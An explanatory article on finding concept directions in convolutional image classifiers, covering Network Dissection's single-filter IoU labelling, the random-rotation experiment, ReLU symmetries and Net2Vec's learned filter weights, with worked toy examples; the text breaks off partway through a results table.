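# Recovering concept directions from the filters of convolutional networks

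## Filters, directions and labelled concepts

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to recognise what an image shows. It passes the image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network learns in training and applies at every position of the image. The final layers turn the filters' responses into an answer such as "dog" or "kitchen". Nobody chooses what each filter responds to, such as fur or wheels, and training does not label the filters, so anyone who wants to know what the middle layers represent has to work it out afterwards.

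Researchers often recover concept directions using images that people have already labelled with concepts. They run the trained network on the images and look for the filter, or the weighted combination of filters, whose responses follow the labels. In their survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy". They call a method supervised if it starts from concepts that people have specified in advance, usually through labelled examples. A supervised method finds a list of weights for each label, and that list is the concept direction. Unsupervised methods group the network's responses first, and people name the groups afterwards.

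### What a convolutional layer puts out

A filter produces one number at each position, its activation, which is high where the filter's pattern is present. A filter's activations form a grid called an activation map, and the output of one filter is called a channel. A layer with K filters therefore has K channels and produces K activation maps, all on the same grid.

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its main test case. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters on a grid of 13 × 13 positions (Fong and Vedaldi, *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*), so one image becomes 256 maps of 169 numbers each.

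An activation map shows where one filter responds. The same 43,264 numbers can also be grouped by position, to show how the whole layer responds at one place. The responses of all 256 filters at one position form a patch vector, which is a point in a 256-dimensional space, so the image becomes 169 such points. The name refers to the patch of the original image that can influence the responses at that position.

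Most networks of this kind also set every negative response to zero before passing it on, an operation called ReLU. Fong and Vedaldi take their activations after that step, so the numbers in a patch vector are never negative, though a researcher can give them negative weights.

### A direction as a list of weights

A direction in a layer with K channels is a list of K weights, w₁ to w_K. To project a patch vector onto it, multiply each response by the weight of its channel and add up the products. At position p, where filter k has the response a_k(p), this gives

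m(p) = w₁a₁(p) + w₂a₂(p) + … + w_K a_K(p).

Doing this at every position with the same weights produces a new grid of numbers, m, which is a map of how far each patch vector points along the direction. (A strict projection also divides by the length of the weight vector. That rescales the whole map and leaves its pattern alone.)

Convolutional networks already contain this operation. An ordinary filter with a 3 × 3 window has nine weights for each channel of the previous layer. A filter whose window is a single position has one weight per channel and computes exactly the sum above at every position, which engineers call a 1 × 1 convolution. A concept direction is in effect one extra filter on top of the layer. Its activation map has the same grid as the others, and researchers can use it in all the ways they use an ordinary filter's map.

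A single filter is the simplest direction. If its weight is 1 and every other filter's weight is 0 (a one-hot vector), the projection returns that filter's own activation map, as Fong and Vedaldi also point out. Searching for "the dog filter" therefore means searching for a dog direction among only K candidates.

When a label covers a whole image and gives no location, a researcher can average the image's patch vectors into one vector and project that onto a direction. Projecting each patch vector separately and averaging the resulting map gives the same value, because both are the same weighted sum taken in a different order. A researcher can therefore always apply weights learned from whole images at each position to produce a map, but learning from whole images does not ensure that the map is high in the right place.

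### Images with labelled concepts

Concept datasets use two kinds of label. An image-level label records whether a concept is present, while a mask marks the pixels that the concept covers. Masks take more work to make, but they can also be used to check location.

The best-known example is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it in *Network Dissection* (2017) to score single filters against concepts. They merged five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Fong and Vedaldi count over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. The table below shows the published statistics, with an example label for each category added from a figure in *Network Dissection*.

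| Category | Labels | Example | Source | Average images per label | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | street | ADE | 38 | no |
| Object | 584 | flower | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | yes |
| Part | 234 | headboard | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | yes |
| Material | 32 | metal | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | yes |
| Texture | 47 | swirly | Describable Textures | 140 | no |
| Colour | 11 | pink | computed from pixels | 59,250 | yes |

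The label counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the same rows with a total of 1,197. The sum is 179 higher probably because one label can belong to several categories. In the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, the objects and parts from ADE share a single list of names, and a routine picks a "primary" category for each label. If "door" names an object in one image and a part of a car in another, it is counted in two rows but only once in the total.

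The number of masks fits this explanation. Scenes and textures have labels for whole images only, and Fong and Vedaldi find masks for 682 concepts. The four remaining rows add up to 861, which is again 179 too many. Colour names carry a suffix of their own in the code and cannot collide with anything, so the double counting probably lies among objects, parts and materials. (Fong and Vedaldi also drop eight scenes that have no validation images, which is why they work with 1,189 concepts for image-level tests.)

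The way Bau and colleagues merged the labels in Broden affects what a direction can mean. They combined synonyms and dropped words of position such as "left" and "top", so that each label corresponds to an English word. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The examples used to fit a direction to "leg" therefore include cats. If most of the legs in the data belonged to cats, it would be hard to separate the two concepts using the labels alone.

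The labels are also incomplete. Each source collection covers different things. OpenSurfaces contributors labelled materials, so a photograph from that collection may well contain a dog that nobody marked, and the lack of a dog label is not evidence that no dog is present. Some concepts are also rare. Bau and colleagues kept any label with at least ten images, which is few for fitting 256 weights. A filter that responds to something outside the vocabulary will match no label, however cleanly it responds.

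### Comparing a map with a mask

To compare an activation map with a mask, a researcher has to apply a threshold to the map and enlarge it, because the map is a small grid of graded numbers and the mask is a large grid of yes-or-no values.

Bau and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each filter. They collect its responses at every position of every image and choose the level T_k that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. On a 13 × 13 grid, fewer than one position per image passes on average (169 × 0.005 ≈ 0.85), so the test selects only a filter's strongest responses. They first enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which smoothly fills in values between neighbouring positions, and then apply the cut-off. Fong and Vedaldi use the same cut-off level but apply it before enlarging the map.

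Intersection over union, or IoU, then measures the agreement. It divides the number of pixels that lie in both regions by the number that lie in at least one:

IoU = |map region ∩ mask| / |map region ∪ mask|.

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Missed pixels and surplus pixels both lower it because they enlarge the denominator. To score a whole dataset, both groups sum the intersections and the unions over many images, then divide the first total by the second. This gives large objects more weight than averaging per-image scores would.

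The scores also depend on which images are used. Bau and colleagues sum over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, because some collections lack labels for some categories. Fong and Vedaldi use only images that contain the concept. Under Fong and Vedaldi's definition, a dog filter that also responds to every cat is penalised only for cats in images that also contain a dog. This difference alone means the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

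Even good detectors rarely have a high IoU. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* shows filters from three networks, selected as examples that respond to recognisable things, and their IoU ranges from 0.058 to 0.293.

Part of the shortfall comes from the grid. Successive layers merge neighbouring positions, so deeper maps have fewer, larger cells. AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide, so each of the 13 columns in conv5 covers about 17 pixels. An object that fills 1 per cent of the image covers less than two of the 169 cells. If an object the size of one cell lies half in each of two cells, marking one of them gives an IoU of 1/3 and marking both gives 1/2. Interpolation can smooth the outline, but it cannot recover the lost detail.

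A low IoU at a deep layer can reflect a coarse grid, even where the layer represents the concept well. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the concepts that their learned weights segmented worse than the best single filter did were small, around 1 per cent of the image. They also tested two other classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG16. GoogLeNet's last layer, with a 7 × 7 grid, segmented concepts worse than VGG16's last convolutional layer, with a 14 × 14 grid, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid did better than VGG16's.

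### A toy layer

A small example layer illustrates these definitions. It has three channels, which respond to fur, muzzle and carpet, and four positions in a row. In both images below, a dog fills positions 1 and 2, so the dog mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The maps have already been thresholded, with a far looser cut-off than 0.5 per cent, so they contain only ones and zeros.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
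|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 1: dog on carpet** | | | | |
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Image 2: dog on grass** | | | | |
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is an activation map and each column within an image is a patch vector. The patch vector at position 3 of image 1 is (1, 0, 1) because the carpet there is shaggy and activates the fur filter as well as the carpet filter.

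The one-hot direction (1, 0, 0) uses fur alone as a dog detector. In image 1, its map and the mask share one position and together they cover three positions, so the IoU is 1/3. In image 2, the IoU is 1/2. The score over both images is (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, below the 0.42 average of the separate scores.

The direction (1, 1, 0) adds the fur and muzzle values. Its map for image 2 is (1, 1, 0, 0), which matches the mask exactly. Its map for image 1 is (1, 1, 1, 0), which still marks the shaggy carpet as dog. The average patch vector of image 1 is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5), and its projection onto this direction is 0.75, the same as the average of the map's four values.

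### Three questions about a direction

Suppose a researcher labels the weights (1, 1, 0) "dog". This label could be an answer to any of three questions, and evidence for an answer to one does not settle the other two.

The weights can be used outside the network to find where the concept can be read. We project a layer's patch vectors onto them and use the result to judge whether a dog is present. If this works, the layer contains the information, but we still don't know which cues carry it. For example, if most dogs in a dataset lie on carpets, a positive weight on the carpet channel would help to guess which images contain a dog, even though carpet is not part of a dog.

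The change in patch vectors when a concept is varied can differ from the best weights for reading that concept. On an empty lawn, all three channels are zero. Adding a dog at positions 1 and 2 changes the patch vectors there from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), leaving the carpet channel at zero. Discounting the shaggy carpet in image 1 is still a good reason to give that channel a negative weight, even though adding the dog does not lower its response.

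**What the network used for one prediction** depends on the later layers, which may ignore much of what this layer holds. If the network's score for "dog" depended only on fur, the muzzle would still be easy to read from this layer and would still appear whenever a dog did, but it would not have contributed to the prediction for image 1. Attribution maps are heatmaps that show how much each region of a single image contributed to an output. Some researchers count a feature as a concept only if the network uses it. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite a definition by Poeta and colleagues in which concepts are features "important for the model's decision-making process". By that definition, the muzzle would not be a concept for a network that used only fur, even if a reader could find it reliably.

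## One filter as the detector of a concept

Because a layer has only K filters, a researcher can test each one against every label without fitting any weights. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to do this. They run a trained network over Broden without retraining it, so the method works on any convolutional layer.

### How a filter gets its name

For each filter, the steps are:

1. Record the filter's activation maps for every Broden image.
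2. Enlarge the maps and mark the pixels above the filter's top 0.5 per cent level.
3. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and each of the 1,197 concepts.
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the filter counts as a detector of the concept. Otherwise it stays unnamed.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the different concept names given to its filters, so ten filters named "dog" add only one to the count. They call the concepts counted this way unique detectors.

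In the toy layer, the scores for "dog" over both images are:

| Filter | Positions in both map and mask | Positions in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Muzzle | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Carpet | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The muzzle filter scores highest for "dog", although it covers only half the dog. The fur filter also covers half, but it scores slightly lower because it also marks the shaggy carpet. Both scores are far above the 0.04 threshold, so both filters are labeled "dog", and the layer has two detectors but one unique detector.

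A filter's name depends on which labels are available. Suppose someone has also labelled the carpet at positions 3 and 4 of image 1. The fur filter then has an IoU of 1/4 with "carpet", which would be enough for a name, but the method keeps only "dog" because its IoU is higher, at 0.40. If someone had also labelled muzzles, the muzzle filter would match that label perfectly and be named "muzzle" instead of "dog". Zhou and colleagues point out that a filter can also be more specific than any available label. A filter for the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair" and might get no name.

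### What an IoU above 0.04 means

An IoU of 0.04 is a small overlap. If the marked region and the mask are equally large, 7.7 per cent of each overlaps the other. The method also caps the score, because every filter marks the same small share of the pixels, however large its concept is.

Let a be the share of pixels that the filter marks, c the share that the concept covers, and p the fraction of the marked pixels that lie on the concept. Then

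IoU = pa / (a + c − pa).

If the concept covers more pixels than the filter marks, the best possible score is a/c, when every marked pixel lies on the concept. With a = 0.005, a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels cannot score above 0.1, and one that covers more than 12.5 per cent cannot reach 0.04. (This assumes that the filter marks 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the images used for the score. The limit is higher if its strong responses are concentrated in those images.)

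The same formula gives the p that a filter needs to reach 0.04:

| Pixels the concept covers | Marked pixels that must lie on it | Expected by chance | Part of the concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 19% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 42% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 81% | 10% | 4.0% |

The strong responses of a filter that just passes therefore fall on the concept about 8 to 15 times as often as chance would predict. This association is real, but it does not justify calling the filter "the dog filter" in the ordinary sense, because the marked pixels cover less than 10 per cent of the concept's area and, for a small concept, most of them lie on something else. The method also picks the best of 1,197 labels, so some label is more likely to pass by luck.

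The exact cut-off matters less for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many filters get names but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

A filter with a low IoU can still help tell whether a concept is present. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examine a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes such as airfields and kitchens. One of its filters, unit 150, has an IoU of only 9.0 per cent with aeroplanes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues use this filter's highest response in each image to separate two aeroplane classes from other objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by main object. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else, is 85.6 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing.

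Even this would make a poor aeroplane detector in practice, because only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the filter makes both kinds of error equally often, only about 1 in 85 of the ImageNet images that pass the test shows an aeroplane.

The 0.5 per cent level also affects which names the filters get. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 per cent and found that looser levels gave more filters generic names, such as colours and textures. Two of their filters respond most strongly to paintings and to horses, but at a loose level the best label for both is "brown". This is partly due to the formula, because marking more pixels raises the highest score that concepts covering large areas can reach. But both filters also respond to brown things in general, and "horse" describes only the strongest responses of one of them.

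### Which layers and networks have named filters

In AlexNet, colour and texture names dominate the first two layers, and more object and part names appear in conv5. People's descriptions of the filters follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues sorted the descriptions that human raters had confirmed for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the first layer, 36 of 57 described colours, 19 described textures and 2 described objects. In conv5, 114 of 194 described objects and 12 described colours.

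In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts matched by filters in VGG-16. They changed the method by marking the top 1 per cent of responses and replacing Broden's masks with the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. The last convolutional layer, with 512 filters, matches 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the filters match fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25), along with 9 materials and 8 colours. The segmentation network is a weak reference, with a mean IoU of 23.4 per cent on objects, so some of the mismatch between filters and masks comes from errors in the masks.

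Many filters are labeled with the same concept as another filter. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, a set of photographs in 365 scene classes, 81 of the 256 filters in conv5 qualify as object detectors, but they are labeled with only 40 different objects.

Zhou and colleagues rank architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. From most to fewest, the order is ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count favours networks with many filters, and when they divide by the number of filters, VGG comes first. Bau and colleagues enlarged AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters and replaced the layers after it with a simpler output stage. They found many more unique detectors, although accuracy was half a point lower. Increasing the number of filters further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts.

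The training task also matters. Networks trained to classify scenes have more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. Bau and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which train on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks have many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white images has almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never receives colour as input. On their project page, Bau and colleagues report that no self-supervised task came close to training on ImageNet or on scenes.

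A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how many concept detectors it contains. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2 per cent and produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Retraining the network three times from different random starting weights produced similar numbers of detectors.

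A filter's name can also change if the network is retrained on a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet objects and retrained it on scenes. Of the 256 filters in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Among the filters that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colours in 18. This suggests that many filters respond to a visual pattern that several objects share, and that a filter's name is the object that shows this pattern most often in the data.

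### Comparison with human judgement

Bau and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the names that Network Dissection gave to filters of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each filter tested, a rater saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same filters earlier. The test included only filters for which raters had accepted a human description.

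| Layer | Filters with an accepted description | Human phrases rated as fitting | Network Dissection names rated as fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names are worse than the human ones in every layer, and the gap is largest in conv1. In conv5, according to Zhou and colleagues, they do well for scenes (86 per cent) and objects (75 per cent) but poorly for textures (39 per cent). Raters accepted 96 per cent of the human phrases for the same texture filters, so the patches had something in common that people could describe but the method did not capture. In one case, the method labelled a filter "crosswalk" when people described it as "horizontal lines". Crosswalks contain such lines, but the human phrase is probably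 closer to what the filter detects.

Raters saw only the patches with the strongest responses, so their agreement is no evidence about the filter's weaker responses. The IoU score has the same limitation.

### The argument that filters are special directions

A layer's space has infinitely many directions, and the filters are only one set of axes for it. If most directions matched some concept, there would be nothing special about finding concepts in the filters. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the filters with a random set of axes. Their argument is that:

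- a rotation of the space keeps all the information in the layer, so the network can be just as accurate with it;
- the number of named detectors falls after the rotation;
- so the names depend on the particular axes that the network learned, and not only on the information in the space.

They began with the 256 filters of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. To draw a random rotation Q, with every rotation equally likely, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers and adjusted it so that its rows were at right angles and had length 1. Each row of Q is a new direction, and multiplying a patch vector f(x) by Q gives the rotated vector r = Qf(x). They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 channels of r as if each were a filter.

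The rotation loses nothing because multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes it: f(x) = Qᵀr. If g stands for the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as before. We can check this with two channels of the toy layer. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces fur and muzzle with

u = (fur + muzzle)/√2 and v = (muzzle − fur)/√2,

and we recover fur as (u − v)/√2 and muzzle as (u + v)/√2. The new channel u is active at both of the dog's positions, so here the rotation produces a better dog detector than either filter. Whether rotation reduces the number of names in a real network therefore has to be found by experiment.

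In AlexNet, the rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more the axes moved. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

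They also tested the claim about accuracy by freezing the network up to the pooling step that condenses the conv5 maps, then retraining the last three layers with and without a rotation at that point. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it. The algebra predicts similar results, because the next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and can adjust its weights to cancel the rotation.

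The drop in detectors depends partly on how Network Dissection tests a direction, because it examines only the highest values. That is enough for a filter after ReLU, whose responses are all zero or positive, but a rotated channel mixes positive and negative weights and has strong responses at both ends. Testing only the high end could miss some concepts, though too few to explain the drop. Reversing every axis of a random rotation gives another random rotation, so the low ends should match about as many concepts as the high ends. Testing both ends would therefore at most double the count, from 20 to 40 per cent of the original.

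The remaining 20 per cent shows that random directions in a trained layer still match some concepts well enough to get names, so a name alone is not enough evidence that a particular filter is special. The evidence that the filter axes are special is the difference between the two counts.

Switching filters off provides another kind of evidence. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found the 4 filters of the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced accuracy for "ski resort". These filters match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all 4 lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. So the network relies on small groups of filters for particular scenes. Showing that filters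 are better units for this purpose than other directions would also require removing 20 well-chosen rotated directions and finding a weaker effect.

### Why random directions can look meaningful

The rotation result seems to contradict earlier work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that score highest along a random direction. They did this with handwritten digits and with AlexNet, using images that the networks had not trained on. In both cases, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a straight upper stroke. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that single units are no better than random combinations of units.

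The two studies measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged small sets of top images by eye, and people are good at finding something that a few images share. They did not have to name the shared property in advance or check whether the direction responded to it in other images. They caution that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs. Network Dissection, by contrast, requires a match with an existing label across thousands of images.

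Zhou and colleagues found a case where inspecting the top images and measuring IoU gave different results. After a rotation, the top images for the best "head" direction looked highly consistent, but the direction had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single filter. A person looking only at the top images would have overrated the direction. For most of the concepts they compared, though, the single filter was also better by eye.

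Given Szegedy and colleagues' finding, a researcher who sees ten dogs among the images a filter responds to most strongly still cannot conclude that the filter is special, since a random direction might produce an equally convincing set. Network Dissection goes further, but it uses only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses. The rotation experiment shows that filters match labels better than random directions for these responses, but it doesn't show how they compare for weaker ones.

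### The role of the activation function

Bau and colleagues' experiment does not explain why training would line concepts up with the filters. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) trace this alignment to the activation function (ReLU in many networks), which a network applies to each channel separately after the weighted sums.

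Godfrey and colleagues ask which changes of axes a network could make before ReLU and undo afterwards. Take a layer with two channels and the values (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, we get about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). No matrix applied after ReLU can turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), so the rotation has changed what the layer can pass on. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only reversible linear changes a network can make before ReLU and undo afterwards are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number. Both leave the set of axes in place. Without an activation function, the network could undo any reversible change, so no set of axes would be special.

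Bau and colleagues rotate after ReLU, where later layers can undo the rotation exactly, so their result doesn't show that rotation before ReLU is also harmless. When Godfrey and colleagues applied rotations before ReLU in a small five-layer network and retrained the layers after it, accuracy fell much more than when they only reordered and rescaled the channels.

They also repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. One was a standard ResNet-50, which consists of blocks that each add their result to their input and then apply ReLU. Another was a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and the third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Rotation reduced the share of named channels in the standard ResNet-50, made no difference in the modified one, and increased the share in ConvNeXt.

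The result fits their explanation, but the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer named channels to begin with, so there were fewer for a rotation to remove. The missing ReLU could itself have caused the low count, if ReLU is what aligns concepts with the axes. Network Dissection may also be poorly suited to these layers, whose responses can be strongly negative as well as positive. Inside the blocks, Godfrey and colleagues found that the share of named channels tended to rise with rotation, which they call surprising.

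The analysis by Godfrey and colleagues also casts doubt on Bau and colleagues' suspicion that batch normalisation lowers the number of detectors by letting the network rotate its axes more freely during training. According to that analysis, batch normalisation before ReLU only gives the network more freedom to rescale each channel, and rotations remain impossible to undo. The drop in detectors is well documented, but its cause is uncertain.

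Single filters are therefore a reasonable first place to look for a concept in a layer that ends in ReLU, and a less obvious choice in other layers. The rotation experiment compares filters only with random directions, so even in a ReLU layer, a direction fitted to labelled examples of dogs could match the dog masks better than any single filter.

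## A weighted combination of filters as the concept

Fong and Vedaldi developed Net2Vec to fit such a direction for each concept. They point out that a layer has far fewer filters than there are things to recognise. They use 1,189 concepts from the Broden dataset, or about 4.6 for each filter in AlexNet's conv5. If the layer represents most of these concepts, many of them must share filters, and only a combination of filters can tell them apart.

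Net2Vec fits the weights to segmentation masks where Broden has them, and separately to image-level labels. A concept with both kinds of label gets two vectors, which can be quite different.

### Fitting weights to masks

At each position p, filter k contributes t_k(p) = 1 if its response is above the filter's top 0.5 per cent level, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum of these values, z(p) = w₁t₁(p) + … + w_K t_K(p), then goes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

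M(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(p))).

M is the predicted mask. A position p counts as part of the concept if M(p) is above 1/2, or equivalently if z(p) is above 0. The sigmoid doesn't affect the final mask, but training needs a smooth function whose value changes with small changes to the weights.

These weights apply to ones and zeros, so a response just above the cut-off counts as much as one far above it. On average, only 256 × 0.005 = 1.28 filters are active at a position in conv5. A combination can join up the places where different filters respond strongly, but where no filter is active, the sum is 0 whatever the weights are. It therefore cannot mark a part of a dog that leaves every filter below its cut-off.

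To learn the weights, Fong and Vedaldi compare M with the concept's true mask G, which is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. For a concept that fills 1 per cent of the image, a prediction that marks nothing is right about 99 per cent of the pixels. They correct for this with α = 1 − c, where c is the average share of the image that the concept covers. The loss for one image, which training tries to make as low as possible on average, is

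−Σ_p [α M(p) G(p) + (1 − α)(1 − M(p))(1 − G(p))].

With c = 0.01, one concept pixel has the weight of 99 background pixels. In an image where the concept has its average size, the concept and the background count equally, because each has a total weight of c(1 − c).

Training runs through the images 30 times, in batches of 64, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Both training and scoring use only images that contain the concept, so training never adjusts the dog weights to exclude cats in photographs without dogs.

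In the toy layer, the weights (1, 1, −2) for fur, muzzle and carpet recover the dog exactly in both images:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 1: dog on carpet** | | | | |
| Weighted sum z | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Marked as dog | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Image 2: dog on grass** | | | | |
| Weighted sum z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
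| After the sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marked as dog | yes | yes | no | no |

The IoU over both images is 1, compared with 0.8 for the weights (1, 1, 0), because the negative carpet weight cancels the fur response at position 3.

Other weights produce the same masks. For example, (1, 3, −1) gives sums of 1, 3, 0 and −1 in image 1 and 1, 3, 0 and 0 in image 2. So the masks do not determine a unique dog vector. Image 2 alone would determine even less, because it contains no carpet and the carpet weight could be anything.

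### A loss without logarithms

Fong and Vedaldi describe their loss as binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but their formula has M(p) and 1 − M(p) where the standard one has log M(p) and log(1 − M(p)). This is probably not a misprint, because Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, derived a loss without logarithms from Net2Vec's source code.

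The logarithm matters most where the prediction is badly wrong. Suppose z = −5 at a pixel that belongs to the dog, so M is about 0.007. Leaving aside the size weighting, the slope of the standard loss there is 0.993, close to its maximum, and training raises z quickly. Without the logarithm, the slope is about 0.0066, roughly 150 times smaller, so the pixels with the worst errors have almost no influence on the next step.

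The standard loss is also convex in the weights, so small steps downhill lead towards the lowest value from any starting point. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, use Net2Vec's loss and point out that it is not convex, so training can get stuck short of the best weights. They used it to fit weights to single images from several starting points. In one layer of YOLOv5, a network that locates objects, 73.2 per cent of the fits ended with no overlap when every weight started at 1, compared with 22.2 per cent when every weight started at 0. In MobileNetV3, an image classifier, fewer than 5 per cent failed from any starting point in any of the layers tested.

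Putting the logarithms back does not solve the whole problem. Schwalbe and Schels compared several losses on a small traffic-sign classifier, using the digits on speed-limit signs as concepts. They predicted the centre of each digit instead of its mask, and averaged ten runs for each loss. For the digit 3, ordinary cross-entropy reached an IoU of 0.094 from scratch and 0.473 when they first trained the weights to tell image windows with the digit from windows without it. For the size-weighted loss without logarithms, the same pretraining raised the IoU from 0.138 to 0.308. Size-weighted cross-entropy, the loss Fong and Vedaldi's description amounts to, was numerically unstable. Since training on a convex loss should reach much the same result from either start, the ordinary cross-entropy runs from scratch probably stopped long before the minimum.

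*Net2Vec* therefore reports the weights that one training procedure found, and better weights may exist for some concepts. Different runs can also find different weights. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) calls this instability a major disadvantage of linear concept models and lists non-unique solutions as one possible cause. To address it, the paper trains several times, scales each weight vector to length 1 and averages the vectors. It also replaces most of the loss with a Dice loss, which directly measures the overlap of the two masks. Finally, it enlarges the predicted mask after the sigmoid, because enlarging it before the sigmoid, as Net2Vec does, gives too much influence to pixels on the border between marked and unmarked areas.

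### Fitting weights to image labels

For image-level labels, Fong and Vedaldi average each channel's responses over all positions, without thresholding them. If ā_k is the average for filter k, the estimated probability that the image contains the concept is

f = sigmoid(b + w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_K ā_K).

This is ordinary logistic regression, and its loss includes the logarithms. The constant b sets how high the weighted sum must be for the classifier to answer "present". Training now also uses images without the concept, and Fong and Vedaldi draw equal numbers with and without it. Otherwise, a classifier that always answered "absent" would nearly always be right for a rare concept. The validation images are balanced too, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

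Weights that produce good masks can predict labels poorly. In the toy layer, (1, 1, −2) gives the average patch vector of image 1, a dog on a carpet, a score of 0.5 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.25. An empty lawn scores 0, so these weights rate the lawn as more likely to contain a dog, whatever the value of b. The muzzle channel alone, with weights (0, 1, 0), would separate the dog images from the lawn perfectly, because it averages 0.25 in both dog images and 0 on the lawn. As a mask, it covers only half the dog, but a label classifier needs only enough evidence that a dog is somewhere in the image.

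### How much a combination gains

For most concepts, the learned weights do at least as well as the best single filter on validation images:

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation: concepts where weights match or beat the best filter | Classification: the same |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
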